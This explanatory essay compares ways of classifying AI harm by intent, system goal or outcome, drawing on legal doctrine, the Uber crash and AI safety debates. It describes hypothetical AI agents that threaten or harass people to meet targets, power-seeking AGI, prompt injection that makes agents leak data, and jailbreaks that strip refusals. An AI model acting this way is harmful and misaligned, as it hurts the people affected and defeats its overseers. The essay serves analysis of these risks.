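# Classifying AI harm by intent or by outcome

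## Misuse, accident and the three tests for telling them apart

Legislators classify AI harm when they write rules, researchers when they compile records of incidents, and courts when they decide who is liable for a loss. The most familiar division is between misuse and accident. Misuse is harm caused by a person using an AI system for a wrongful purpose, as when a fraudster has a language model write emails that pass for a bank's. An accident is harm caused by a system behaving in a way its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a cyclist. An accident in this sense can still be somebody's fault. Many writers add a third category, structural risk, which is harm that comes mainly from incentives and surroundings, and would remain even if any single actor behaved differently.

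The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this scheme, dividing its chapter on risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, malicious use means that someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, and malfunctions are cases where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters. The report puts reliability and loss of control under separate headings within malfunctions. A chatbot that gets a date wrong is therefore in the same category as a system that escapes its operators' control, presumably because no person wanted either outcome. The classification does not depend on what the system was pursuing, if anything.

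### Two definitions with two yardsticks

Much of the later discussion starts from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They described misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case, and accident risk as involving harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

These definitions classify misuse by a person's ethics and accident by the gap between what a system did and what somebody wanted it to do. An event can be both. Suppose a stalker asks an AI system for a woman's address, and the system gives him a stranger's address instead. He used the system for a wrongful purpose, and it also did something he did not intend.

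An event can also be neither misuse nor an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes it much easier to find hidden missiles, a state with purely defensive motives may feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if nobody misused an AI system and every system worked as its makers intended. The fighting itself might not involve AI.

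They proposed the structural perspective because of such cases, and explained it through counterfactuals. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, while someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. In many situations, though, changing any one person would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to learn what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

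Structural risk is hard to treat as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure primarily as a lens that can also be applied to the other two. For example, publication pressure may lead a laboratory to release a model that propagandists then exploit, which is misuse with a structural cause. The usual example for accidents is the fatal Uber crash of 2018, where competitive pressure lay behind an apparent accident. If structure is only a lens, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The term can still be reserved for harms where incentives matter most, but the post warns that such a category has vague boundaries. The definition above has this problem because it relies on the word "mainly".

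Misuse can also mean using a system in a way that does not accord with the provider's intended purpose. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the European Union's AI Act in coding events this way. This definition often picks out the same events as wrongful purpose does, but not always. Read literally, it covers a well-meaning person's reliance on a chatbot for something its provider never meant it to do. It excludes fraud committed with a system built for fraud, because the provider intended that use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, even lists users who "unknowingly misuse the system" under unintentional harm. Readers can't assume that the word means the same thing in any two documents.

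### The three tests

Behind these vocabularies lie three ways of sorting a harm.

- The human-intent test sorts a harm by whether a person aimed at it.
- The system-goal test sorts a harm by whether the AI system was aiming at it, as an end or as a means.
- The outcome test sorts a harm only by what happened, to whom and how badly.

Researchers have offered formal definitions to settle whether a machine can aim at anything. For now, this section uses the everyday sense, in which a chess program sacrifices a knight as a means to winning, but a program that crashes and loses the game was not aiming to lose.

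The usual distinction between misuse and accident does not match any single test. "Misuse" depends on human intent. "Accident" also requires a human intention, but only as a standard for judging the system's behaviour. It covers both systems that broke down and systems that competently pursued something nobody wanted, and only the system-goal test separates the two. The nuclear case fails both the human-intent test, because nobody aimed at the war, and the system-goal test, but by outcome it would be among the worst harms on the list.

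### The legal ladder

Criminal lawyers have long used finer categories than intended and unintended. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts purposely when he consciously aims to cause the result, and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen or guarded against is a blameless accident and falls outside all four categories.

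The Code's mental states form a ladder because a higher state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If recklessness is enough for an offence, for example, so is knowledge or purpose.

The Code's "knowingly" closely matches what English lawyers call oblique intent, which means acting while knowing that a harm one does not seek is virtually certain to follow. The textbook case, which Expert Witness credits to a 1987 article by Williams, is a man who blows up an aeroplane in flight to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers and would presumably be content if they all survived, but he knows that they almost certainly won't.

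English judges took decades to settle where oblique intent ends and recklessness begins. The leading decision is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), in which a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that a result someone foresees as virtually certain counts as intended, whereas talk of substantial risk blurs the line between intention and recklessness. In 1974 the same court had upheld a murder conviction after a trial judge asked only whether the defendant knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. Judges therefore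 moved the boundary by choosing to require more foresight for intent.

In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) grade AI failures as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious, and they disclaim any connection with the legal terms. They call a failure negligent if people did not foresee it but could have, and intentional if somebody deliberately caused it without malice. The scheme has no obvious place for a person who sees the risk, does not want the harm and goes ahead anyway. This omission is a real defect because commercial pressure produces a good deal of that behaviour.

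### What an engineer means by an accident

Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. They acknowledge that this departs from engineering usage, and they quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who in 1995 defined an accident as an event that is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and that results in at least a specified level of loss. The parenthesis matters. Road planners know fairly well that people will die on the roads next year, and those deaths will still be accidents. On this definition foreseeability does nothing to take an event out of the category, and a finding of negligence doesn't either. (Whether the word nonetheless lets careless people off is a dispute of its own.)

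The wording later became looser. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines an accident as an "undesired or unplanned" event that results in a loss, replacing the earlier "and" with "or". Her lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, go further by equating accident with loss and including the intentional losses that security deals with. An attacker plans the sabotage, but the plant's owners and neighbors neither planned nor wanted it, and Leveson takes their point of view. More recently, her *Safety-III* defined safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, as identified by the system's stakeholders.

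In practice this is very close to the outcome test. The work begins with a list of losses, which can include odd items. For a spacecraft bound for an icy moon, one list included killing or mutating any organisms that live there and failing to collect the scientific data. An accident requires a loss, so if a chemical plant releases poison and nobody is downwind, Leveson classes the release as an incident. Engineers work this way because they want to keep the system out of dangerous states whatever the cause, and a relief valve has to work whether a saboteur or a tired technician raised the pressure.

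### One set of threats and four operators

An invented example shows how much the tests' results can differ. A man who runs a small debt-collection business puts into service an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. The agent reads debtors' files, writes to the debtors and adjusts its letters according to who pays. The man is both the deployer, who puts the system into service, and the user, who gives it its task. Another company, the developer, built the agent. One week the agent writes to forty debtors threatening to have them arrested, which it has no power to do. Several borrow from relatives to pay.

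The letters, the debtors and the fear are the same in every version of the story. Only the operator changes.

- He ordered the threats.
- He expected them and did not care. During a trial run he had watched the agent turn to threats when debtors ignored it, and he left it on because the money was coming in.
- He failed to check. He never read a single letter, though any sensible person in his trade would have.
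- He could not have known. He tested the agent with care and read a sample of letters every morning, but the developer changed the underlying model overnight without telling him, and the threats went out before he woke. (The developer may have something to answer for.)

Assume for the moment that in each version the agent threatens people because frightened debtors pay.

| The operator | Rung of the ladder | Human-intent test | System-goal test | Outcome test |
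|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered the threats | purpose | aimed at | aimed at, as a means | forty people threatened |
| expected them and did not care | oblique intent or recklessness | not aimed at, though perhaps intended in law | aimed at, as a means | forty people threatened |
| failed to check | negligence | not aimed at | aimed at, as a means | forty people threatened |
| could not have known | blameless accident | not aimed at | aimed at, as a means | forty people threatened |

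Taken strictly, the human-intent test separates the man who gave the order from the other three. That is uncomfortable, because most people would think the man who watched it happen and shrugged is much closer to the one who gave the order than to the one who was asleep. The ladder distinguishes the man who shrugged from the one who was asleep, but applying it requires knowing a great deal about what he was thinking as he watched.

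Even then, his rung can depend on how one describes the harm. Suppose he has a thousand debtors and knows that the agent threatens about one in a hundred. Any particular debtor is unlikely to be threatened, so he is at most reckless towards her. But if the cases are independent, the chance that nobody receives a threat is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000, so he knows that someone is virtually certain to receive one. The reported reasoning in *Woollin* concerns one father and one child and does not settle which description should govern. Software that deals with thousands of people will raise this problem constantly.

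The system-goal column is the same in every version because the agent's reasons were the same. If those reasons changed, the column would change even if nothing about the operator did. For example, if a software fault had pasted the threats into the letters from an old template, the agent would not have been aiming at them in the versions where nobody gave an order. The man who never checked would still be just as negligent.

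Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms group the versions differently. If the operator ordered the threats, they are misuse. If he merely tolerated them, they are plausibly misuse, since his conduct was unethical, and also an accident if the developer never intended the agent to threaten anyone. The remaining versions are accidents. A structural description fits all four if rival firms with the same agent would take over his accounts and send the same letters.

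### What the sorting is for

The best classification depends on its purpose, and one purpose is choosing remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that concern about misuse leads towards restricting access and punishing culpable people, while concern about accidents leads towards building systems that engineers can interpret and that do not fail badly in new circumstances. For structural causes, they look to regulation, liability and shared norms. Prosecution would deal with the debt collector who ordered the threats, but it would not help the debtors of the one who was asleep, who need the developer to test its updates.

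Assigning responsibility depends mostly on the person's state of mind. In *Woollin*, the defendant's state of mind alone determined whether the killing was murder or manslaughter. The *Model Penal Code* does allow a legislature to impose absolute liability for some offences, with no culpable state of mind required, which is close to the outcome test.

People who count incidents have reason to classify them by outcome, because intent is much harder to record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) tallies the kinds of harm in incident records up to the end of August 2026, using a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Such a tally can be made without establishing anyone's intent, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes is often difficult to discern and may shift over time.

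Forecasting next year's threats, however, requires knowing why this year's happened, and the count of forty is little help with that. The man who ordered them will look for another agent if this one starts to refuse. If a faulty template caused them, deleting it will stop them. An agent that has learned that fear brings in money is harder to predict, because a ban on threats of arrest may only lead it to threaten something else.

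## Arguments over sorting by human intent

In January 2023, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked his colleagues to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. His post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the chance that AI kills everyone or does permanent damage on a similar scale. Other AI safety researchers replied beneath the post, and several defended the distinction. Their exchange covers many of the main arguments for and against the human-intent test.

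### The case that falls between the words

Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to other people, as he would expect with any unregulated technology that can do serious damage to outsiders. He compares this to climate change. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

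Krueger argues that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes a person who sees the danger, would rather it didn't happen, and goes ahead for the money. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests that the developers had nefarious purposes and that the technology did exactly what they wanted. Anyone who thinks only in terms of accident and misuse will overlook what he considers the main danger. In a later addition to the post, he said that he objected mainly to the dichotomy and less to either word.

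The argument depends mostly on the prediction, and Krueger gives little support for it. He points out that even the disaster stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI escaping human control, are full of teams racing each other and rationalising cut corners. This is some evidence about how people imagine the problem, but much weaker evidence about how often developers will knowingly gamble.

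The rest of the argument is weaker than it may seem. Krueger's case can be classified under the human-intent test as one where nobody aimed to cause harm. The problem, as with the debt collector who shrugged, is that a careful but unlucky firm would be classified the same way. "Misuse" may also be broader than Krueger allows. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it as unethical use, and risking other people's lives for profit is unethical on most views, so his main case falls between the categories only if misuse requires malice.

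### What "accident" implies

Much of the argument under Krueger's post was about whether the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah thought it does nearly the opposite when applied to a technology or product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it suggests that the structure was at fault rather than any particular person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

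Steven Byrnes argued that people can be to blame for accidents. He gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. He also cited the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which used the word "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. On the other side, Olivier Coutu observed that road-safety professionals are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is at fault. A child who breaks a vase and says it was an accident is asking for less blame. Byrnes answered that a parent who replies "you should have been more careful" accepts that it was an accident and blames the child anyway.

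These disagreements are about English usage, and how AI might cause harm doesn't depend on who is right. Both sides can cite real usage. Shah himself accepted that, outside the deployment of technology, "accident" does suggest a lack of blame.

No one found a better word than "accident" either. Rob Bensinger thought it sounded minor, since people use it for breaking a plate, but he also objected to the alternatives. When one commenter proposed "disaster", he replied that a deliberate mass killing is a disaster too. Another proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger expected that a machine-learning researcher who heard this would not feel reckless about her work and would conclude that the warning didn't apply to her. He also thought it would draw attention to the psychology of developers and away from the properties of the AI.

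To test how much of the dispute was verbal, Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if "accident" were replaced everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the system did not specifically intend and desire. Krueger still objected, partly because he thought readers would go on assuming that nobody could have foreseen the event. He also thought the phrase left out many of the ways in which things could go wrong, because it assumes that there is one system and one group of people who start it.

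### Whether anybody wanted it

Byrnes defended the human-intent test mainly because it corrects a common mistake. He contrasted two catastrophes in which an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) kills every human. In the first, the people who turned it on wanted this, and in the second they did not. Specialists worry mostly about the second. Newcomers tend to assume that the danger must come from a person ordering the killing, and Byrnes finds that they keep assuming this however often he corrects them.

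Krueger agreed that the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that introduced many researchers to the subject. But he thought people who hear only that nobody wants the catastrophe would imagine either a conscious machine going rogue or a boring reliability bug. He also replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident."

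Suppose a company estimates that its new system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and releases it because a competitor is about to release something similar. Someone picturing a terrorist needs to know that nobody wanted the deaths, but would be badly misled if the explanation stopped there. Byrnes's question is worth asking, but the answer leaves out most of what anyone would want to know about this company.

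Bensinger defended the concepts as very natural, even if the terminology was not ideal. He thought extinction was a poor example of their use, because the distinction is clearer when developers control their AI and use it to establish a totalitarian state or to damage humanity's long-term prospects in some lesser way. He proposed that if someone tries to become dictator but loses control of his AI, the result should count as an accident, because his aims do not matter if he is completely unable to achieve them, and the events will look much like any other accident.

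This rule makes sense for an engineer, who has to solve the same control problem whatever the user intends. But it is a strange way to assign blame, since it groups a man who tried to enslave the world with a careful laboratory. Under Bensinger's rule, the would-be dictator's intention counts only if the system carries it out, so the classification depends largely on how well he could control the system rather than on what he intended. "Completely unable" also leaves out partial success. If the AI kills the dictator's rivals on his orders and then turns on everyone else, the early deaths are misuse and the later ones are accidents, even though the same man caused both by pursuing the same plan.

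### Two armies

Byrnes also described a case that he classed as neither accident nor misuse. Two countries are at war, and each has an AGI. Each country's generals want their AGI to help win the war, even if that means killing people in the other country and innocent bystanders. Between them, the two systems kill everyone. This wasn't an accident, Byrnes argued, because the systems did what their designers wanted. It wasn't necessarily misuse either, because he did not think that either side had to be a "bad actor" for it to happen.

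Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and that intentions may be best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes was asking about the conduct of each system, and the generals had accepted the kind of killing that their own system did. But Krueger was asking about the total killing, which no general had accepted. Someone can intend every part of a plan without intending the combined result when an enemy carries out a similar plan on the same day.

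The case is less clear-cut than Byrnes made it, because misuse depends on whether the purpose was wrongful. If A started the war to take its neighbour's land, then A's generals were misusing their AI, but B's may not have been. Byrnes's verdict holds if both sides had defensive motives and neither purpose was wrongful. Classifying the deaths therefore requires judging the war as well as knowing what the generals intended.

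"Structural" is an obvious label for the case, but it also needs care. Structural harm is supposed to remain if any single actor behaves differently, yet some people in B would presumably have survived if A's generals had switched off their system. Gentler generals in A, under the same pressure once B's system was attacking, would probably have fought in much the same way. The harm therefore looks structural if one imagines replacing the people, but much less so if one imagines the same people acting differently.

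Byrnes regarded such puzzles as edge cases. He worries most about an AI that seeks power and kills everyone, which its designers clearly did not want. Krueger thinks that the large majority of existential risk is structural. Their disagreement is factual, so changing the terminology will not settle it. Byrnes came to agree that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy for AGI risk, but he kept a narrower distinction between an AI doing what its designers specifically intended and an AI doing what they never wanted.

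### The Uber crash

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a real case of the kind Krueger had in mind, on a much smaller scale. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately turned the braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Business Insider, drawing on employees and internal documents, reported that the decision was partly meant to impress him on a ride planned for around April.

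The official US accident investigation, published nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, complicates their account because it gives some support to the commentators who blamed the vision system. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. It therefore did not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits.

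The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Uber's design choices had made things worse. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If a crash could not be avoided after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually, but it would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

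Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* reported that the car avoided the crash in 17 of 20 of Volvo's simulated tests. So Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main point still holds, although it fits Volvo's braking system better than Uber's.

The NTSB, however, named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as contributing factors. Prosecutors had already decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This outcome fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier warning that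 thinking in terms of misuse and accidents draws attention to the last step in a causal chain, which here was the operator's inattention.

Nobody intended Herzberg's death, so sorting by human intent classifies it as an unintended harm. That is correct but omits most of what matters about the case. Even Uber's state of mind was mixed and could fall under two levels of legal culpability. The NTSB found that Uber did not adequately manage the "anticipated" risk from its software's limitations, which could support a charge of recklessness. It also found that Uber did not adequately recognise how easily an operator's attention drifts when a machine is driving, which seems closer to negligence.

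### Grading intention

An obvious repair is to replace the yes-or-no question with degrees, as Scott and Yampolskiy do. Their four levels (accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious) separate careful companies from careless ones. They code the Uber crash as negligent, but negligent failures in their scheme are unforeseen, and the NTSB found that Uber had anticipated part of the danger. The code fits Uber's neglect of its operators' attention better than its handling of the software. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that these codes are unavoidably somewhat subjective.

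Some of Scott and Yampolskiy's other codes depend heavily on whose intention counts. They label the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged for 36 minutes, both accidental and malicious. Somebody had placed trades maliciously, and other people's trading programs were not ready for them. They count China's automated censorship of mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media as an intentional failure. The software does what its owners want, but they call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the effects harmful.

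They also disagree with Bensinger about the would-be dictator. They define a failure as malicious if somebody started it in order to cause harm, even if a different harm followed. The dictator's escaped AI is therefore malicious for them and accidental for Bensinger. Read literally, their definition also makes the two armies' war malicious, since the generals on both sides meant to harm somebody, including any generals who were only defending their country. This is hard to accept, and it follows from considering whether people intended harm but not whether that intent was justified.

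*A Different Approach to AI Safety* names one of the missing cases, a type of unintentional harm it calls "inappropriate deployments". These occur when somebody puts an immature system into service, or when people are harmed because they misunderstood what a system could do. They involve no abuse and often result from a lack of diligence in working out a system's limits, for which builder and user share responsibility. The same proceedings argue that debates about open AI models concentrate on malicious people and overlook casual abuse, inappropriate deployment and well-intentioned developers, which account for many of today's most pressing risks. This is similar to Krueger's complaint, but it concerns ordinary harms.

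Finer grades of intent answer the objection that the human-intent test groups people who knowingly take risks with people who are blameless, but they require evidence of what people anticipated, which can be hard to get. It took a federal investigation to establish what Uber had anticipated about a single car.

### Different remedies, and remedies that conflict

The strongest reason to keep the distinction is that different causes call for different remedies, as in the debt collector's case. A commenter under Krueger's post illustrated this with guns. Better safety protocols can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, and better laws and security can prevent some school shootings, but neither will do much about guns in wars, where better international relations might. Krueger allowed that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts, but said he had found it counterproductive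 every time he could recall seeing it in writing. He added that AI is very unlike guns. That doesn't answer the argument, because he did not explain why the difference would stop remedies from varying with the cause.

It assumes, however, that the remedies are at least compatible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some of them conflict. They consider future AGI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work, and they call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI is dangerous because power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with goals that nobody chose would have a reason to take power from people. But aligning it creates another danger, since people with harmful aims might direct it. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow it, but could with an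 aligned one.

They do not think this is a strict dilemma. One way out is to align the system with everyone whose interests count morally, so that it could not be turned against any of them. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be aligned enough to prevent a takeover but not enough to be useful to a conspirator. The worst mixture is also possible, where a system is obedient enough to carry out a single catastrophic crime but not aligned enough to prevent a takeover. A system might also match people's current goals without following them as they change. That would make a long conspiracy harder, but it could soon leave the system misaligned.

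They think the tradeoff is plausible for several current techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which also makes it better at explaining how to do something dangerous. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but users get around the refusals with carefully worded prompts, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Whoever controls the model can use the same techniques to give it worse goals. "Corrigibility", which safety researchers want because it lets people correct a system, also lets people redirect it.

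The invented debt-collection agent from earlier shows how this complicates the argument from remedies. If the agent threatens debtors against its owner's wishes, the obvious repair is to make it follow his wishes more closely. But the same repair makes the agent more useful to an owner who wants the threats. It is still worth asking whether a harm served or defeated somebody's purpose, because otherwise nobody would notice this conflict. But it is a mistake to apply the remedy that matches one type of harm without checking whether it can make the other type worse.

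Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their conclusion is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They explain how alignment could make catastrophic misuse easier but do not measure the effect. They also identify work that may avoid the tradeoff, such as robustness research. This research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which could block some misuse without making the system more obedient.

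Social measures look even more promising. Weaker competition between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability and checks on customers could all reduce both dangers. (Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is harder to judge. It gives more people the chance to misuse the model, but it also helps independent safety researchers and makes it less likely that a few people will hold all the power.) Most of these measures act on the incentives that Krueger wanted people to notice, and a regulator can adopt them without predicting whether the next disaster will be deliberate. The regulator will still need the distinction to decide what outside assessors should test, because checking that a model follows its user's instructions is different from checking that it refuses harmful ones.

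## Intent spread across many people and agents

The human-intent test is easy to apply when one person wants a harm, knows how to cause it and acts, as the debt collector who ordered the threats did. But one person may have the purpose and another the knowledge, while software takes the action. This is distributed intent, in which several people or agents each hold part of the purpose or knowledge behind a harm and none holds all of it. If an investigator asks each person whether he aimed at the harm, everyone may truthfully say no.

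This can happen in at least five ways. They are easy to confuse, partly because in some of them a culprit exists but is hard to find.

### A vague instruction

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose owner tells it to reduce churn, the rate at which customers leave. The agent discovers that messages that make customers feel guilty reduce cancellations, and it escalates to harassment. The agent chose this method itself. Because no human intended the harassment, the human-intent test classifies it as unintended.

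Ignorance is a fair excuse for an owner who could not have expected what his agent did. But some managers keep their instructions vague because they would rather not know the method. In *Designing Responsibility*, an account of blame in large organisations, the political theorist Thompson (2017) accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. On this account, an executive can be to blame for an act she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An owner who sets an agent a steep target and never asks how it met the target will struggle to use this excuse. His instruction may be identical to the innocent owner's, so the wording alone can't settle what he intended.

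### A project in harmless pieces

Suppose a fraudster splits his scheme into tasks and gives each one to a different freelancer or AI agent. One compiles a list of names, another writes a polite letter, and another builds a payment page. Each task looks like ordinary office work, and the freelancers don't know what their tasks are for.

The fraudster holds all of the intent, so strictly speaking it is not distributed. The scheme is misuse, and the human-intent test classifies it correctly once someone questions the fraudster. But a company that checks each request to its model separately will see only the errands.

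The case is harder when there is no fraudster. A user gives an agent a broad goal, and the agent divides it into tasks for other agents. The user never sees the plan, and those agents have no record of the goal. The plan can then harm somebody even though no person ever had it in mind.

Contributors can also know a project's purpose without caring about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, the United States pays for physics research to win the space race, and a graduate student takes the money because he wants a career and has a mortgage to pay. He works on rockets but has no interest in beating the Soviet Union. If the project were harmful, he, like the fraudster's freelancers, would not have aimed at the harm. But he would have known about it, so the law could treat him as more culpable than them.

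### A stranger who redirects the agent

A web page can contain text written as an instruction to any agent that reads it. An agent visiting the page for its owner may follow the instruction and send private data to whoever planted it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker wants data but may not know whose agent will read the page. The owner, who knows what the agent can reach, does not want the data sent.

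The attacker's ignorance shouldn't matter much, since a thief who takes the first suitcase off the carousel still intends to steal. The attack is misuse by an outsider, but it will look like an accident to anyone who considers only what the agent's owner intended.

That is roughly what happens in the taxonomy that Chocron and colleagues propose. They sort harm by the intent of the operator, meaning whoever deployed the agent. Harm is unintentional if the operator did not seek it, and intentional if he used the agent to cause or facilitate it. They then divide unintentional harm by its source:

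- Agent-side failures include misreading a goal, as with the churn agent.
- Operator-side failures include faulty settings and overbroad mandates such as "resolve all complaints".
- Environment-side failures occur when outside content redirects the agent.

They instead divide intentional harm by its target, which may be a computer system, an individual, a group, a shared resource such as an open encyclopaedia, or another AI system.

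Chocron and colleagues classify hijacked agents under environment-side failures, which are a kind of unintentional harm. They acknowledge that the attacker is the "proximate cause" and that this should affect what happens after investigators find the operator. But anyone who counted incidents with their taxonomy would record the theft as unintentional, even though it was deliberate. The theft would also be missing from the attacks on computer systems, because the taxonomy lists targets only for intentional harm.

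Their choice makes more sense given what they want the taxonomy for. They are trying to trace harmful agents to the accounts behind them by planting distinctive content where an agent will read it and having the company that hosts the model search its logs for that content. Simple markers should be enough to trace the innocent owner of a hijacked agent, who, unlike a malicious operator, has no reason to filter them out.

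Even for this purpose, investigators need to know whether an operator is hiding more than what the operator intended, because people hide for reasons unrelated to the harm under investigation. Suppose a stranger hijacks a swindler's agent and uses it to steal from a hospital. The swindler did not seek that theft, so he is a benign operator by the paper's definition. But he already filters what his agent reads to protect his own scheme, so the simple markers will fail.

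The other boundaries are also uncertain. "Reduce churn" is about as broad a mandate as "resolve all complaints", yet one is the agent's failure and the other the operator's. The debt collector who watched the threats and shrugged would be benign too, since he did not seek them. (Chocron and colleagues do say that their categories leave open whether an operator is responsible.)

### Actions that do harm only in combination

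Critch and Russell (*TASRA*, 2023) use the flash crash of 2010 to illustrate harm without a responsible party. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. Scott and Yampolskiy coded the same crash as partly malicious. Both descriptions can be right, but one malicious trader does not explain why everyone else's programs made the crash so much worse.

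The actions can even be identical. In another example from *TASRA*, a chatbot persuades one person to spend his lunch break in Central Park, and he has a relaxing walk. If a million copies of the chatbot persuade a million people, the park becomes terribly crowded. Each copy's advice would have been fine if the others hadn't given the same advice.

Further investigation might identify a culprit in the fraud or the hijacking, but it would not in this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which severe environmental damage is a side effect of many people's separate projects. No single polluter has enough effect to intend damage on that scale, and the polluters as a group are too loosely connected to intend anything.

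### Members who each know a part

Knowledge can also be scattered within one organisation. Suppose a tester knows that an agent becomes abusive when its deadline is short, and a saleswoman he has never met knows that a new customer works to short deadlines. Together they know enough to predict the abuse, but neither could have predicted it alone. Thompson observes that people who know about a defect may be unable to fix it, and those able to fix it may not know about it, though he thinks they usually should. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, some American courts have treated a company as knowing whatever its employees know between them, but this doesn't establish that the company intended the harm.

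### Critch and Russell's six types

Critch and Russell, two computer scientists at Berkeley, wanted an exhaustive classification of society-wide harms from AI. They based it on fault trees, which safety engineers use to split the possible causes of a failure with questions whose answers cover every case. Their questions concern accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The tree ends in six types of risk, and they illustrate the first four with short fictional stories.

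1. Diffusion of responsibility: no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. In one story, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of the people they reject turn to theft, police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and the new arrests make its predictions worse for the unemployed. In another, competing firms automate their management until they form a "production web" that trades within itself, needs no people, and uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people depend on.
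2. Bigger than expected: a unified group created the technology but did not expect it to have a major impact. A company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and somebody accidentally leaks it to people who put it to use. In a second story, an advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends hear the same suggestion to get away from their sources of stress, and leave their jobs or colleges together.
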